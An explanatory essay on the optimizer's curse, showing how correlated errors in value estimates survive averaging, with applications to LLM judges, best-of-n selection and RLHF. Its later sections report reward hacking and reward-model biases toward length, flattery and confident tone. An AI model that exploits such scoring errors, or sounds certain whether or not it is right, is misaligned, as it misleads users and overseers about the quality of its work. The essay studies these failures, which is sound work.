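# Correlated errors in value estimates and why averaging does not remove them

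## Picking the best estimate, and three kinds of error

The optimizer's curse is a bias that appears when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. A company that ranks investment projects by forecast profit does this, and so does a developer who has a language model write ten answers to a question and keeps the one with the top score. Every estimate contains some error, and an option is more likely to be picked if its value is overestimated. The chosen option's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if the estimation method has no bias for or against any option.

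The size of the bias depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. One analyst may be too optimistic about every project, which correlates the errors across options. Several analysts may all overrate the same project, which correlates the errors across estimators. An estimator is anything that assigns values to options, such as a person, a formula or a trained model. People usually reduce error by averaging the answers of more estimators, but averaging does not remove a mistake that all of them make.

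### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They define an option's true value as the value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, and the estimate as the value a study on a real budget produces. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The estimates are unbiased, since over many repetitions each option's estimates average to its true value. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets zero.

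The bias does not depend on the options being equal or on a normal distribution. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. The winner has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero, and the winner's error must average zero or more. The proof does not require independent errors. Correlation can change the size of the bias, but as long as the estimates are unbiased, it cannot make the winner's estimate too low on average.

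More options make the bias larger. If N options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is too high by σ × m_N on average, where m_N is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of options N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m_N | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.63 |

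The expected maximum, m_N, grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 10 options to 100 adds about one standard deviation, and a further fortyfold increase adds only slightly more than that. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2025), in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables*, derives an upper bound. For any positive t, exp(t × m_N) is at most the expected value of exp(t × maximum), which is at most N × exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives m_N ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). For 4,096 draws this bound is 4.08, not far above the actual 3.63. For four draws it is 1.67 against 1.03, so it is a poor approximation when N is small.

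The effect can be large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions, four versions at a time, and keeps a version if it does better on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on separate ones. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The loops reused the same test questions every round, so these gaps reflect many selections rather than one.

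### Overstatement and regret

Two quantities measure what can go wrong. The overstatement is the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value, on average. The regret is the true value of the best available option minus that of the chosen option. In the example with three worthless options, the overstatement is 0.85 and the regret is zero, since no choice could have done better. Gelman (2026), in a post titled *The optimizer's curse*, also stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be sound.

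Overstatement and regret diverge further when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with independent errors of standard deviation one. (The original article's figures for the overstatement were too low because of a mistake in the simulation.) As Δ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the overstatement falls from 0.85 to 0.54 to 0.21, while the chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% to 92%. Regret is zero at Δ = 0, because the options are equally good. It rises to about 0.3 at Δ = 1, where 27% of choices are wrong and each wrong choice loses one or two units, then falls below 0.2 at Δ = 2, because mistakes are much rarer.

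Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and moving it toward the value expected before the study, a Bayesian remedy that Muehlhauser explains for a general audience in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If true values and errors vary equally, for instance, each estimate should move halfway. This removes the overstatement, provided the assumed amounts of variation are right. But when every option has the same prior expectation and every estimate is equally noisy, all the estimates move by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. The decision maker is no longer disappointed, but still picks the same option and has the same regret.

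### Choosing among a language model's answers

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns language models, because developers now select model outputs by estimated value on a very large scale. The estimator is often a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to score outputs. In the usual method, described in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model until the difference between its two scores predicts which response people prefer. Developers also use language-model judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to grade responses.

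The simplest use of such scores is best-of-n. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score, as Yu, Wu and Block (2026) define it in *From Curiosity to Caution*. This is Smith and Winkler's decision problem with responses as the options. Best-of-n requires no further training of the language model, but each extra response takes computing time, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that the returns diminish.

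Developers can also use the reward model to train the language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors but, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, does not correct them. Researchers call it reward hacking when scores rise because of those errors and not because the responses got better.

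An ensemble combines the scores of several estimators into one, usually by taking their mean. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models on the assumption that different models make different mistakes, so that if one model scores a bad response too highly, the others will score it low. An ensemble helps less when its models make the same mistakes.

### Offsets, shared errors and private errors

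Suppose M estimators, numbered j, score N options, numbered i. The error e_ij is the value that estimator j assigns to option i minus the option's true value. It has three parts:

e_ij = b_j + a_i + c_ij

The offset b_j is the same for every option that estimator j scores. For example, an analyst who overestimates the oil in a field will overvalue every plan for developing it. The shared option error a_i is specific to option i and is the same for every estimator. The private error c_ij is specific to estimator j's score of option i. The shared option errors and private errors have mean zero and variances σ_a² and σ_c² respectively, and all of them are independent of one another. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same split to analyse panels of language-model judges. The split is a simplification, because two judges from one company may share an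 error that a judge from another company does not make.

Two judges score two equally good answers, one long and one short, each with a true value of zero. Judge 1 gives every answer one point too many. Both judges give the long answer 0.8 points too many because it is long. By chance, judge 1 also marks the long answer down by 0.3 and judge 2 marks it up by 0.3. Judge 1 therefore scores the long answer 1.5 and the short one 1.0, while judge 2 scores them 1.1 and 0. The averages are 1.3 for the long answer and 0.5 for the short one. Averaging cancels the private errors. Judge 1's offset raises both averages by half a point, so it does not affect the order. The long answer leads by 0.8, which is the shared option error.

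Another common safeguard is re-scoring, which means estimating the winner's value again with a new estimator that wasn't used to choose it. The table shows how re-scoring affects each part of the error.

| Part of the error | Ranking the options | Averaging M estimators | Re-scoring the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset b_j | Cannot change the winner | The mean offset stays in the reported value | The new estimator's offset replaces the old one |
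| Shared option error a_i | Can change the winner | Stays in full | Comes back in full |
| Private error c_ij | Can change the winner | Variance falls to σ_c² / M | A fresh error with mean zero replaces it |

An offset doesn't change an estimator's ranking of the plans, because it adds the same number to every score. It can still distort the reported value. If some estimators are too generous and others too strict, their offsets tend to cancel in the average. But part of the offset may be common to all estimators, for example because every analyst relied on the same inflated survey of the oil field. Neither averaging nor re-scoring by another analyst with the same survey removes that part from the reported value.

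Offsets occur in real reward models. Training on comparisons determines only the difference between two scores, so, as Eisenstein and colleagues explain, adding any constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how well it fits the data. The constant doesn't affect which response has the highest mean score, but it matters if a developer combines the scores by taking the lowest one. A reward model with a very low constant would then always give the lowest score, so its scores alone would determine every choice. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the scores toward zero.

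An estimator can look accurate overall and still be poor at picking the best option, because whatever shifts all the options equally does not affect their ranking. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a language-model judge score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, which does not help in choosing a response. Picking the response the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect choice would have achieved. Frequent ties among the judge's scores contributed to the poor result.

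The shared option error is the troublesome one because it affects the choice and neither averaging nor re-scoring removes it. It is also hard to detect. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated three language models rating 120 requests by learners of English, and gave the models a common bias toward longer requests. The panel's combined ratings had a reliability of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, and a correlation of 0.88 with the average of three simulated human raters. Yet each standard deviation of extra length raised the models' ratings by 0.23 points more than the human ratings. The reliability and agreement statistics did not reveal this bias because they cannot distinguish a bias common to all the models from a real difference in quality. Kishore found it only by testing whether length explained the gap between the models' ratings and the human ones.

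Afrin and Shihab prove limits on overstatement and regret that treat the parts of the error separately. Let v be the variance of the part of the averaged error that differs between options. If the errors are normal, the overstatement is at most the mean offset plus √(2v ln N), and the regret is at most 2√(2v ln N). The offset does not appear in the limit on regret. That limit has a factor of two because a worse option can win through an error in its own favour or an error against the best option. Averaging cannot remove the part of v that comes from shared option errors.

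### A running example

In this example, ten options all have a true value of zero. Offsets are zero, and each estimator's error on each option is normal with variance 1. Half of that variance comes from shared option errors and half from private errors, so σ_a² = σ_c² = 0.5, and any two estimators' errors on the same option have a correlation of 0.5. If the choice relies on a single estimator, the average overstatement is m_10, or 1.54. Shared and private errors each contribute 0.77 to this winner's luck because their variances are equal. Regret is zero because the options are equally good.

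The example leaves two questions. If one estimator's errors are correlated across the ten options, is the winner's value overstated by more or less than 1.54? And if different estimators' errors on the same option are correlated, why does adding estimators not reduce the overstatement to zero?

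## Errors common to all options make selection bias smaller

In the running example, offsets are zero and a single estimator's errors on the ten options are independent. In practice, one estimator's errors are often correlated because they share an offset, like that of the analyst who overestimates the oil in a field. If the total amount of error stays the same, this correlation brings the overstatement below 1.54, even though the individual estimates are no more accurate. The overstatement shrinks because less of the error differs between options, and only that part can affect which option wins.

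### Equally correlated errors

With one estimator, the error on option i is the offset b plus a part d_i that is specific to that option. This specific part combines the shared option error and the private error, which differ only when there are several estimators. Let σ² be the variance of the whole error and ρ_o the correlation between the errors on any two options. The errors on two options share only the offset, so the offset's variance is ρ_o × σ². That leaves a variance of (1 − ρ_o) × σ² for each specific part.

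Since every option has a true value of zero, the option with the largest specific part wins:

highest estimate = b + max(d_1, …, d_N)

The offset averages zero over many decisions. The specific parts are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ_o), so the largest of them averages m_N times that amount. This gives

overstatement = σ × m_N × √(1 − ρ_o)

For ten options and σ = 1, the results are as follows.

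| Correlation across options ρ_o | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

Because of the square root, moderate correlation has a modest effect. A correlation of 0.5 removes only 29% of the overstatement, and halving it requires a correlation of 0.75.

These figures hold the total variance fixed, so a larger offset leaves less variance for the specific parts. If the offset is instead added to the existing errors, the overstatement doesn't shrink. Suppose the specific parts keep their variance of 1 and the analyst also makes an offset error with variance 9. The total variance is 10 and the correlation is 0.9, but the overstatement is √10 × 1.54 × √0.1, which is still 1.54, and the analyst picks the same option as before. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee a small overstatement, since the total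 variance may be high too.

Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, studied selection bias in genetics, where researchers measure thousands of genes and follow up those with the largest apparent effects. They proved that normal errors with variance 1 and correlation ρ_o between every pair of options produce exactly the same selection bias as independent normal errors with variance 1 − ρ_o, whatever the options' true values are. The result holds at every rank, including the top.

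This result can also be applied to Smith and Winkler's figures for three options with different true values (−1, 0 and 1). At a correlation of 0.75, the errors act like independent errors with half the standard deviation, so the gaps between the options are twice as large relative to the noise. The overstatement falls from 0.54 to about 0.1, the chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 92%, and regret falls from about 0.3 to below 0.1. So if the total variance is fixed, correlation across options also leads to better choices.

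### The offset stays in the reported value

At a correlation of 0.9, the winner's estimate is too high by only 0.49 on average. But the shared offset has a standard deviation of 0.95, so in any single decision all ten estimates may be about one unit too high or too low. Because the offset shifts them all equally, the ranking can still be right when every estimate is far off.

An error shared by all options is also harder to correct than the overstatement from picking the highest estimate. An analyst who knows the number of options and the size of the errors can calculate the average overstatement and subtract it. With independent errors, the corrected estimate for the chosen option has a standard error of 0.59. At a correlation of 0.9, the average overstatement is smaller, but the standard error after the correction is 0.97.

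Tan and colleagues show more generally that correcting for selection bias can reduce the total squared error by at most the sum of the squared biases at each rank. For equally good options, this sum shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ_o. With ten such options, the correction can remove 79% of the squared error if the errors are independent, but only 8% if their correlation is 0.9. They conclude that the correction is unnecessary when the correlation is close to one, because almost no selection bias is left. The error shared by all options remains, and finding it requires outside information.

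Whether the offset matters depends on how the company uses the estimate. Suppose each of ten drilling plans would lose a million dollars and the analyst overvalues all of them by three million. The company may well choose the best plan, but it should not drill at all. According to a Chinese-language summary of *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler discuss "value added", the estimated value of the recommended option minus that of the default, which the company would otherwise have chosen. If the default is another drilling plan valued by the same analyst, the offset cancels. If the default is to leave the oil in the ground, its value is zero however much oil the analyst expects, so the value added includes the whole offset.

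### Correlated errors and correlated true values

Smith and Winkler expected positive correlation to be normal in practice, because analysts build their estimates for different options from the same inputs. For example, the estimates for all the strategies for a research project may depend on one estimate of the chance of technical success. They illustrate the effect with two equally good options, in a passage that Ben-Haim reprints. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker then picks an overvalued option. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

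If the fixed amount is one unit, the overstatement in this example is (1 − ρ_o)/2. It falls linearly from 0.5 to zero as ρ_o rises from zero to one, whereas in the normal case it falls with the square root of 1 − ρ_o. The overstatement shrinks in both cases, but the rate depends on the distribution of the errors.

Negative correlation increases the overstatement. In the two-option example it reaches a full unit when the errors are perfectly opposed, because one estimate is then always too high. This could happen if an analyst divides a fixed total between two products and can only overrate one by underrating the other. With more options the effect is limited, because many errors cannot all be strongly opposed. If the errors on N options are equally correlated, their correlation cannot be below −1/(N − 1). For ten options the lowest possible correlation is −0.11, which raises the overstatement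 in the normal case from 1.54 to 1.62.

Positive correlation between the true values has the opposite effect and makes selection bias larger, according to the summary of *The Optimizer's Curse*. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction does not affect either finding.

Suppose a donor ranks ten charities by estimated effectiveness, where true effectiveness has a standard deviation of 1, the errors have a standard deviation of 2, and all are normally distributed. Only the parts that differ between charities affect the ranking. Let T be the variance of the charity-specific part of the true values and D the variance of the charity-specific part of the errors. Counting only these parts, the top charity's estimate is m_N × √(T + D) above the average, and a fraction D/(T + D) of this lead is error. The overstatement is therefore m_N × D/√(T + D). Correlated errors make it smaller by reducing D, while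 correlated true values make it larger by reducing T.

| Correlation of errors | Correlation of true values | Overstatement | Winner's true lead over the average charity | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.90 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 3.04 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

The donor finds a charity that is much better than average when the errors are strongly correlated. But if the true values are strongly correlated, the charities are nearly equally effective, so the winner's lead is almost entirely luck. Regret also falls in that case, but only because the donor has little to gain from choosing well.

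### Differences between errors

An error in a shared input can affect some estimates more than others. Suppose an analyst estimates a project's chance of success at 50% when it is really 40%. Plan A costs 38 and earns 100 if the project succeeds, while plan B costs 15 and earns 50. Their true values are 2 and 5, so B is better. The analyst's estimates are 12 and 10, so A looks better. Both errors come from the same wrong number and are perfectly correlated, but the error on A is twice as large.

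Errors affect the choice only to the extent that they differ between options. For two equally good options with normal errors, the overstatement is about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between the errors. If the estimated chance of success has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the errors on plans like A and B have standard deviations of 10 and 5, and their difference has a standard deviation of 5. The overstatement is then 2.0, compared with 4.5 if the analyst had estimated the chance of success independently for each plan.

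The Sudakov–Fernique inequality extends this to any number of options. It compares two sets of normal errors with mean zero. If the difference between the errors on every pair of options has at least as much variance in the first set as in the second, the largest error is on average at least as large in the first set. An earlier result, Slepian's inequality, also requires each option's error to have the same variance in both sets, but its conclusion is stronger. It shows that the largest error is at least as likely to exceed any given level in the set with the lower correlations.

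If all the errors have variance σ², the difference between two of them has variance 2σ² × (1 − ρ), where ρ is their correlation. By the inequality, raising any of the correlations without changing the variances cannot increase the overstatement when the options are equally good and the errors are normal. If every pair in the ten-option example has a correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, the overstatement must lie between 0.97 and 1.29, even if the correlations differ. These limits are the values for equal correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, respectively. When the options differ in true value, the inequality still applies to the average highest estimate, but the winner's true value changes too, so the inequality does not determine how the overstatement changes.

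*Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a planner who decides how much capacity to build and where. The planner assumes that demand and travel are independent, which makes the cost estimates wrong. A mistake that raises every plan's cost equally does no harm, but a smaller one can be expensive if it makes a close competitor look cheaper than the best plan. Similarly, a wrong figure for malaria deaths can change the ranking of charities because it distorts the estimates only for malaria charities.

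### Shared and separate test questions

Developers who compare language models can choose how correlated the errors in the scores are. If every model answers the same test questions, a sample that happens to be easy raises all the scores together, acting as a common offset. If each model answers a different set of questions, an easy sample raises only that model's score.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much errors common to all options affect selection bias. The options were either eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter language model, which differed in the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model reasoned step by step, or up to 16 small classifiers on datasets such as handwritten digits. They scored every option on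 all the available questions and treated the result as its true accuracy. Then they drew small samples of questions, either one sample for all the options or an independent sample for each, and picked the option with the highest score. They repeated this 20,000 times for each of 448 combinations of dataset, number of options, number of questions and sampling method.

Winning scores were much less inflated when the options shared questions. When all eight options answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the winning score was on average 3.09 percentage points above the best option's true accuracy. When each option answered eight questions of its own, also 64 in total, the gap was 18.87 points. Because the winner was not always the best option, its score exceeded its own true accuracy by more, 3.5 points with shared questions and 21.4 with separate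 ones. Across all the comparisons, separate questions inflated the winning score by a median of 4.9 times as much as shared ones.

Correlation explains only part of this gap, because each option answers an eighth as many questions when the questions are separate. That alone makes the standard deviation of its score √8, or 2.8, times as large. In the study, the largest error among the eight options averaged 24.1 points with separate questions and 5.2 with shared ones. If each option had answered 64 questions of its own, the average would have been about 8.5 points, so the larger samples account for the drop from 24.1 to 8.5 and the correlation for the drop from 8.5 to 5.2. By the √(1 − ρ_o) formula, the drop from 8.5 to 5.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

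Real differences in accuracy also widen the gap, because once the errors are small, the best option usually scores highest and luck adds little to its score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes a similar pattern over time. As test results come in, the bias grows mainly while the options are close together, and barely grows once one has a clear lead.

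The results for regret are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, sharing the questions reduced regret from 2.54 points to 0.44. But with eight options and 64 questions, separate questions gave lower regret in six of the nine groups of options that Viakhirev and colleagues tested. These figures are weak evidence about which method chooses better, because most of those six groups consist of options that get nearly every question right. Several such options will often score 100% on a sample of eight questions, so the choice depends heavily on how the experiment breaks ties.

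### Why the worst case is larger for correlated errors

Viakhirev and colleagues also proved limits on the largest error that hold for any distribution, and these seem at first to contradict the rest of this section. If V is the sum of the error variances of all N options, the largest error is at most c × √V on average. The constant c depends on how the errors may be related, and it is larger for errors with zero or positive correlation than for independent errors. The last column below applies the limits to ten options with a total variance of 10, as in the running example.

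| Permitted errors | Constant c | Limit for ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | √((N − 1)/(2N)) | 2.12 |
| No negative correlation between any two | (N − 1)/N | 2.85 |
| Any | √((N − 1)/N) | 3.00 |

Independent errors have zero correlation, so they belong to the second row as well as the first. The second row also includes errors that are uncorrelated but still depend on one another, and these produce the higher limit. In the worst case, one of the ten options, chosen at random, has an error of +2.85, and each of the other nine has an error of −0.32. These errors are slightly negatively correlated, because a high error on one option means low errors on the rest. Adding the same small random offset to all ten makes every correlation zero without changing which option ranks first. The average overstatement is 2.85, almost twice the 1.54 for independent normal errors.

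This cannot happen if the errors are jointly normal, because normal errors with zero correlation are independent. The constants compare the worst distribution in one class with the worst in another, and don't describe what happens when the correlation increases. A more detailed limit in the same paper does. It depends on the variances of the differences between pairs of errors, as the Sudakov–Fernique inequality does, but it does not require normal errors. For equally correlated errors with variance σ², it works out to

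largest error on average ≤ σ × (N − 1)/√N × √(1 − ρ_o)

With ten options and σ = 1, the limit is 2.85 when the correlation is 0, 2.01 when it is 0.5, and 0.90 when it is 0.9. The worst case therefore shrinks by the same factor as the normal case, √(1 − ρ_o).

The errors in the experiments were also far below the limits. The largest error was typically 37% of its limit with shared questions and 75% with separate questions. Correlations can also be negative even when the questions are shared. At least one pair of the 16 classifiers that sorted wines had negatively correlated scores, so Viakhirev and colleagues had to use the limit for errors of any kind.

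## Errors tied to a feature: one value model's systematic biases

Most shared errors affect only the options with a particular feature. A wrong figure for malaria deaths distorts the estimates only for malaria charities, and a reward model that gives extra points for bullet lists overvalues only the responses that contain one. Unlike an offset that applies equally to every option, such an error can change which option is chosen, and it recurs whenever the same estimator scores options with that feature.

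### Families of options

Suppose an estimator scores 100 equally good options that fall into ten families of ten, for example ten answers in each of ten writing styles. Each error is the sum of a family error, shared by all ten members, and an individual error. Both are normal with variance 0.5. The total variance is therefore 1, as in the running example, and the errors on two options in the same family have a correlation of 0.5.

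The overstatement is about 2.36. It must be at least 2.18, because choosing the family with the largest family error, and then the member of that family with the largest individual error, would add 1.54 × √0.5 = 1.09 to the overstatement at each step, and the highest of all 100 estimates is at least as high as the one chosen this way. By the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, the overstatement is at most 2.51, the figure for 100 independent options.

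Grouping the errors into families therefore removes only 6% of the overstatement, whereas a correlation of 0.5 among all 100 options would remove 29%. A family's shared error cancels only when two of its members are compared, and each option is compared with nine members of its own family and 90 options from other families. Even if all the members of each family had identical errors, the choice would still be among options with ten different errors.

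| Correlation within a family | Overstatement with ten families | Part due to the family error | Overstatement if all 100 options had this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 0.92 | 1.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.97 | 1.43 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the family error accounts for about two fifths of the overstatement. Each new prompt brings 100 new answers with new individual errors, but family errors persist, so an estimator that overvalues numbered lists on one prompt will overvalue them on the next. As a result, the same few styles win most of the decisions, whereas each style would win about a tenth if all the errors were individual. But anyone who discovers a family error can subtract it from every later estimate, which is impossible with individual errors.

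### Features that vary in degree

Length, confidence and flattery vary in degree. In the simplest model of a bias tied to one of these features, the error on option x is δ × φ(x), where φ(x) is the amount of the feature in x and δ is how much each unit of it raises the estimate without raising the true value.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, similarly describe a reward model's scores as a weighted sum of features plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with any of them. The weights depend on the responses used to fit them as well as on the reward model, so a weight for length that fits a test set may be wrong for the responses that a language model writes after training.

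Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points for every word and makes no other errors. Suppose also that a language model's answers to a prompt are equally good, and that their lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. Best-of-100 then picks the longest answer, which has about 325 words on average and so scores about 1.25 points more than an average answer. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points would inflate the winning score by the same amount. When the options are a random sample from a fixed source, a feature bias of this kind inflates the winning score no more than noise with the same standard deviation does.

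The two errors behave differently once an optimizer can create new options instead of picking from a sample. Training can make the language model write 2,000-word answers, which raises the overstatement to 18 points. Noise isn't tied to a feature that training can increase, so the only way to find a larger random error is to look at more options. The largest of N random errors grows no faster than √(2 ln N), so an overstatement of 18 points, or 36 standard deviations of the noise, would take more than 10²⁸¹ options.

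An optimizer can push some features further than others. It can always make an answer longer, but agreement with the user has a maximum. The formula may also fail far from the estimator's training data, where errors can be worse than a straight line would predict. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated agent that earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The agents that supplied the training data rarely entered the other room, and the learned reward function sometimes gave very high values to places there. When the researchers trained new agents on this fixed reward function, almost as many did much worse than the original agents as did much better, and those that did worse earned almost no true reward.

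### Training with a KL penalty

The usual penalty for moving away from the original language model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π₀(y) and π(y) be the probabilities of output y before and after training, for a given prompt. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs. Training seeks the probabilities that maximize

average reward − λ × KL divergence

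where λ is the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, a 2026 paper on training with a model's own outputs, gives a short derivation of the optimum. A Lagrange multiplier μ keeps the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − λ × (ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + μ = 0

so ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/λ plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

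π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a weaker penalty makes the growth steeper.

Now suppose the reward is the sum of the true quality v(y) and an error e(y), so the factor becomes exp(v(y)/λ) × exp(e(y)/λ). Suppose also that the errors are normal with variance σ² and independent of one another and of quality, and that there are very many outputs at every level of quality. The error factor then has the same average, exp(σ²/(2λ²)), at each level, and this average cancels when Z normalizes the probabilities. The trained model's outputs therefore have the same distribution of true quality as if the reward had been perfect.

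The noise still inflates the reward. Multiplying the error's normal distribution by exp(e/λ) moves its mean from 0 to σ²/λ, so the reward is overstated by that amount, and adds σ²/(2λ²) to the KL divergence. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the same two quantities for a normally distributed reward. With σ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the noise adds 0.9 points to the average reward and 4.5 to the KL divergence without changing quality.

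Noise does reduce quality if developers fix the KL divergence instead of λ, perhaps to keep the trained model within a certain distance of the original. If true quality is also normally distributed, with the same variance as the noise, half of the permitted divergence comes from favoring outputs whose value was overestimated by chance. Developers must then raise λ by a factor of √2 to stay within the limit, which reduces the gain in quality by 29%.

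Suppose 1% of the original model's outputs contain a feature unrelated to quality, and the reward model overvalues outputs with that feature by δ = 0.5. Because of this bias, training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(δ/λ).

| Penalty strength λ | Factor on the odds | Share of outputs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
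| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

At λ = 0.1 the feature adds only about 0.3 points to the average reward, a third of what the noise added. But the bias made a rare habit usual in the outputs, and the noise had no visible effect on them. Judging by score inflation alone would therefore understate the bias relative to the noise.

Selecting from a sample is much less powerful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that best-of-n reweights each output according to the rank of its reward. The weight is at most n, so best-of-10 cannot raise a feature from 1% of outputs to above 10%.

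The outputs that gain most from noise have errors around σ/λ standard deviations above the mean, so the calculation holds only if there are enough outputs for such errors to occur. When σ/λ is 3, that takes about a hundred outputs of each quality, and when it is 5, a few hundred thousand. A language model can write far more than that, but training uses only a sample of them, and the lucky outputs share nothing that the model could learn in order to produce more. Real training therefore picks up less noise than the formula implies. A feature such as length, by contrast, does carry over from one prompt to the next.

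It matters even more that the errors are independent of answer quality. Suppose they average zero everywhere but have a standard deviation of 0.3 for bad answers and 0.2 for good ones. At λ = 0.1, the noise multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(4.5 − 2), or about 12. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a general formula for the true reward lost by training on an imperfect reward. The loss depends on exp(error/λ), so it can grow very fast as the penalty weakens, but it is zero if the error is independent of true quality.

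The formula for π(y) also describes perfect optimization, which common training methods don't achieve. On a summarization task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the reward gained at each KL divergence with the theoretical maximum. Best-of-n came close to the maximum, while three widely used training algorithms stayed well below it. An ideal optimizer would therefore amplify the feature by a factor of 148, but actual training may amplify it less.

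### Biases measured in reward models

To measure a feature bias, researchers must separate the feature from quality, since a longer answer may also be more complete. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest the same. They scored the pairs with four reward models and three language-model judges, and asked three people to choose the better response in each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and the reward models did so on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

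A strong preference for a feature is not always an error. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred it too, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs. Across the five features, though, the average correlation between the amount of a feature and the choices made was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model.

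Part of the cause may lie in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. During training, a model can learn to use such small imbalances as a shortcut for predicting human choices. All four reward models were trained on data from the same collection, so they may well share these biases, which would then be shared option errors in an ensemble.

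The direction of a bias can differ between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. An older model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded, while several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

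All five models also penalized uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

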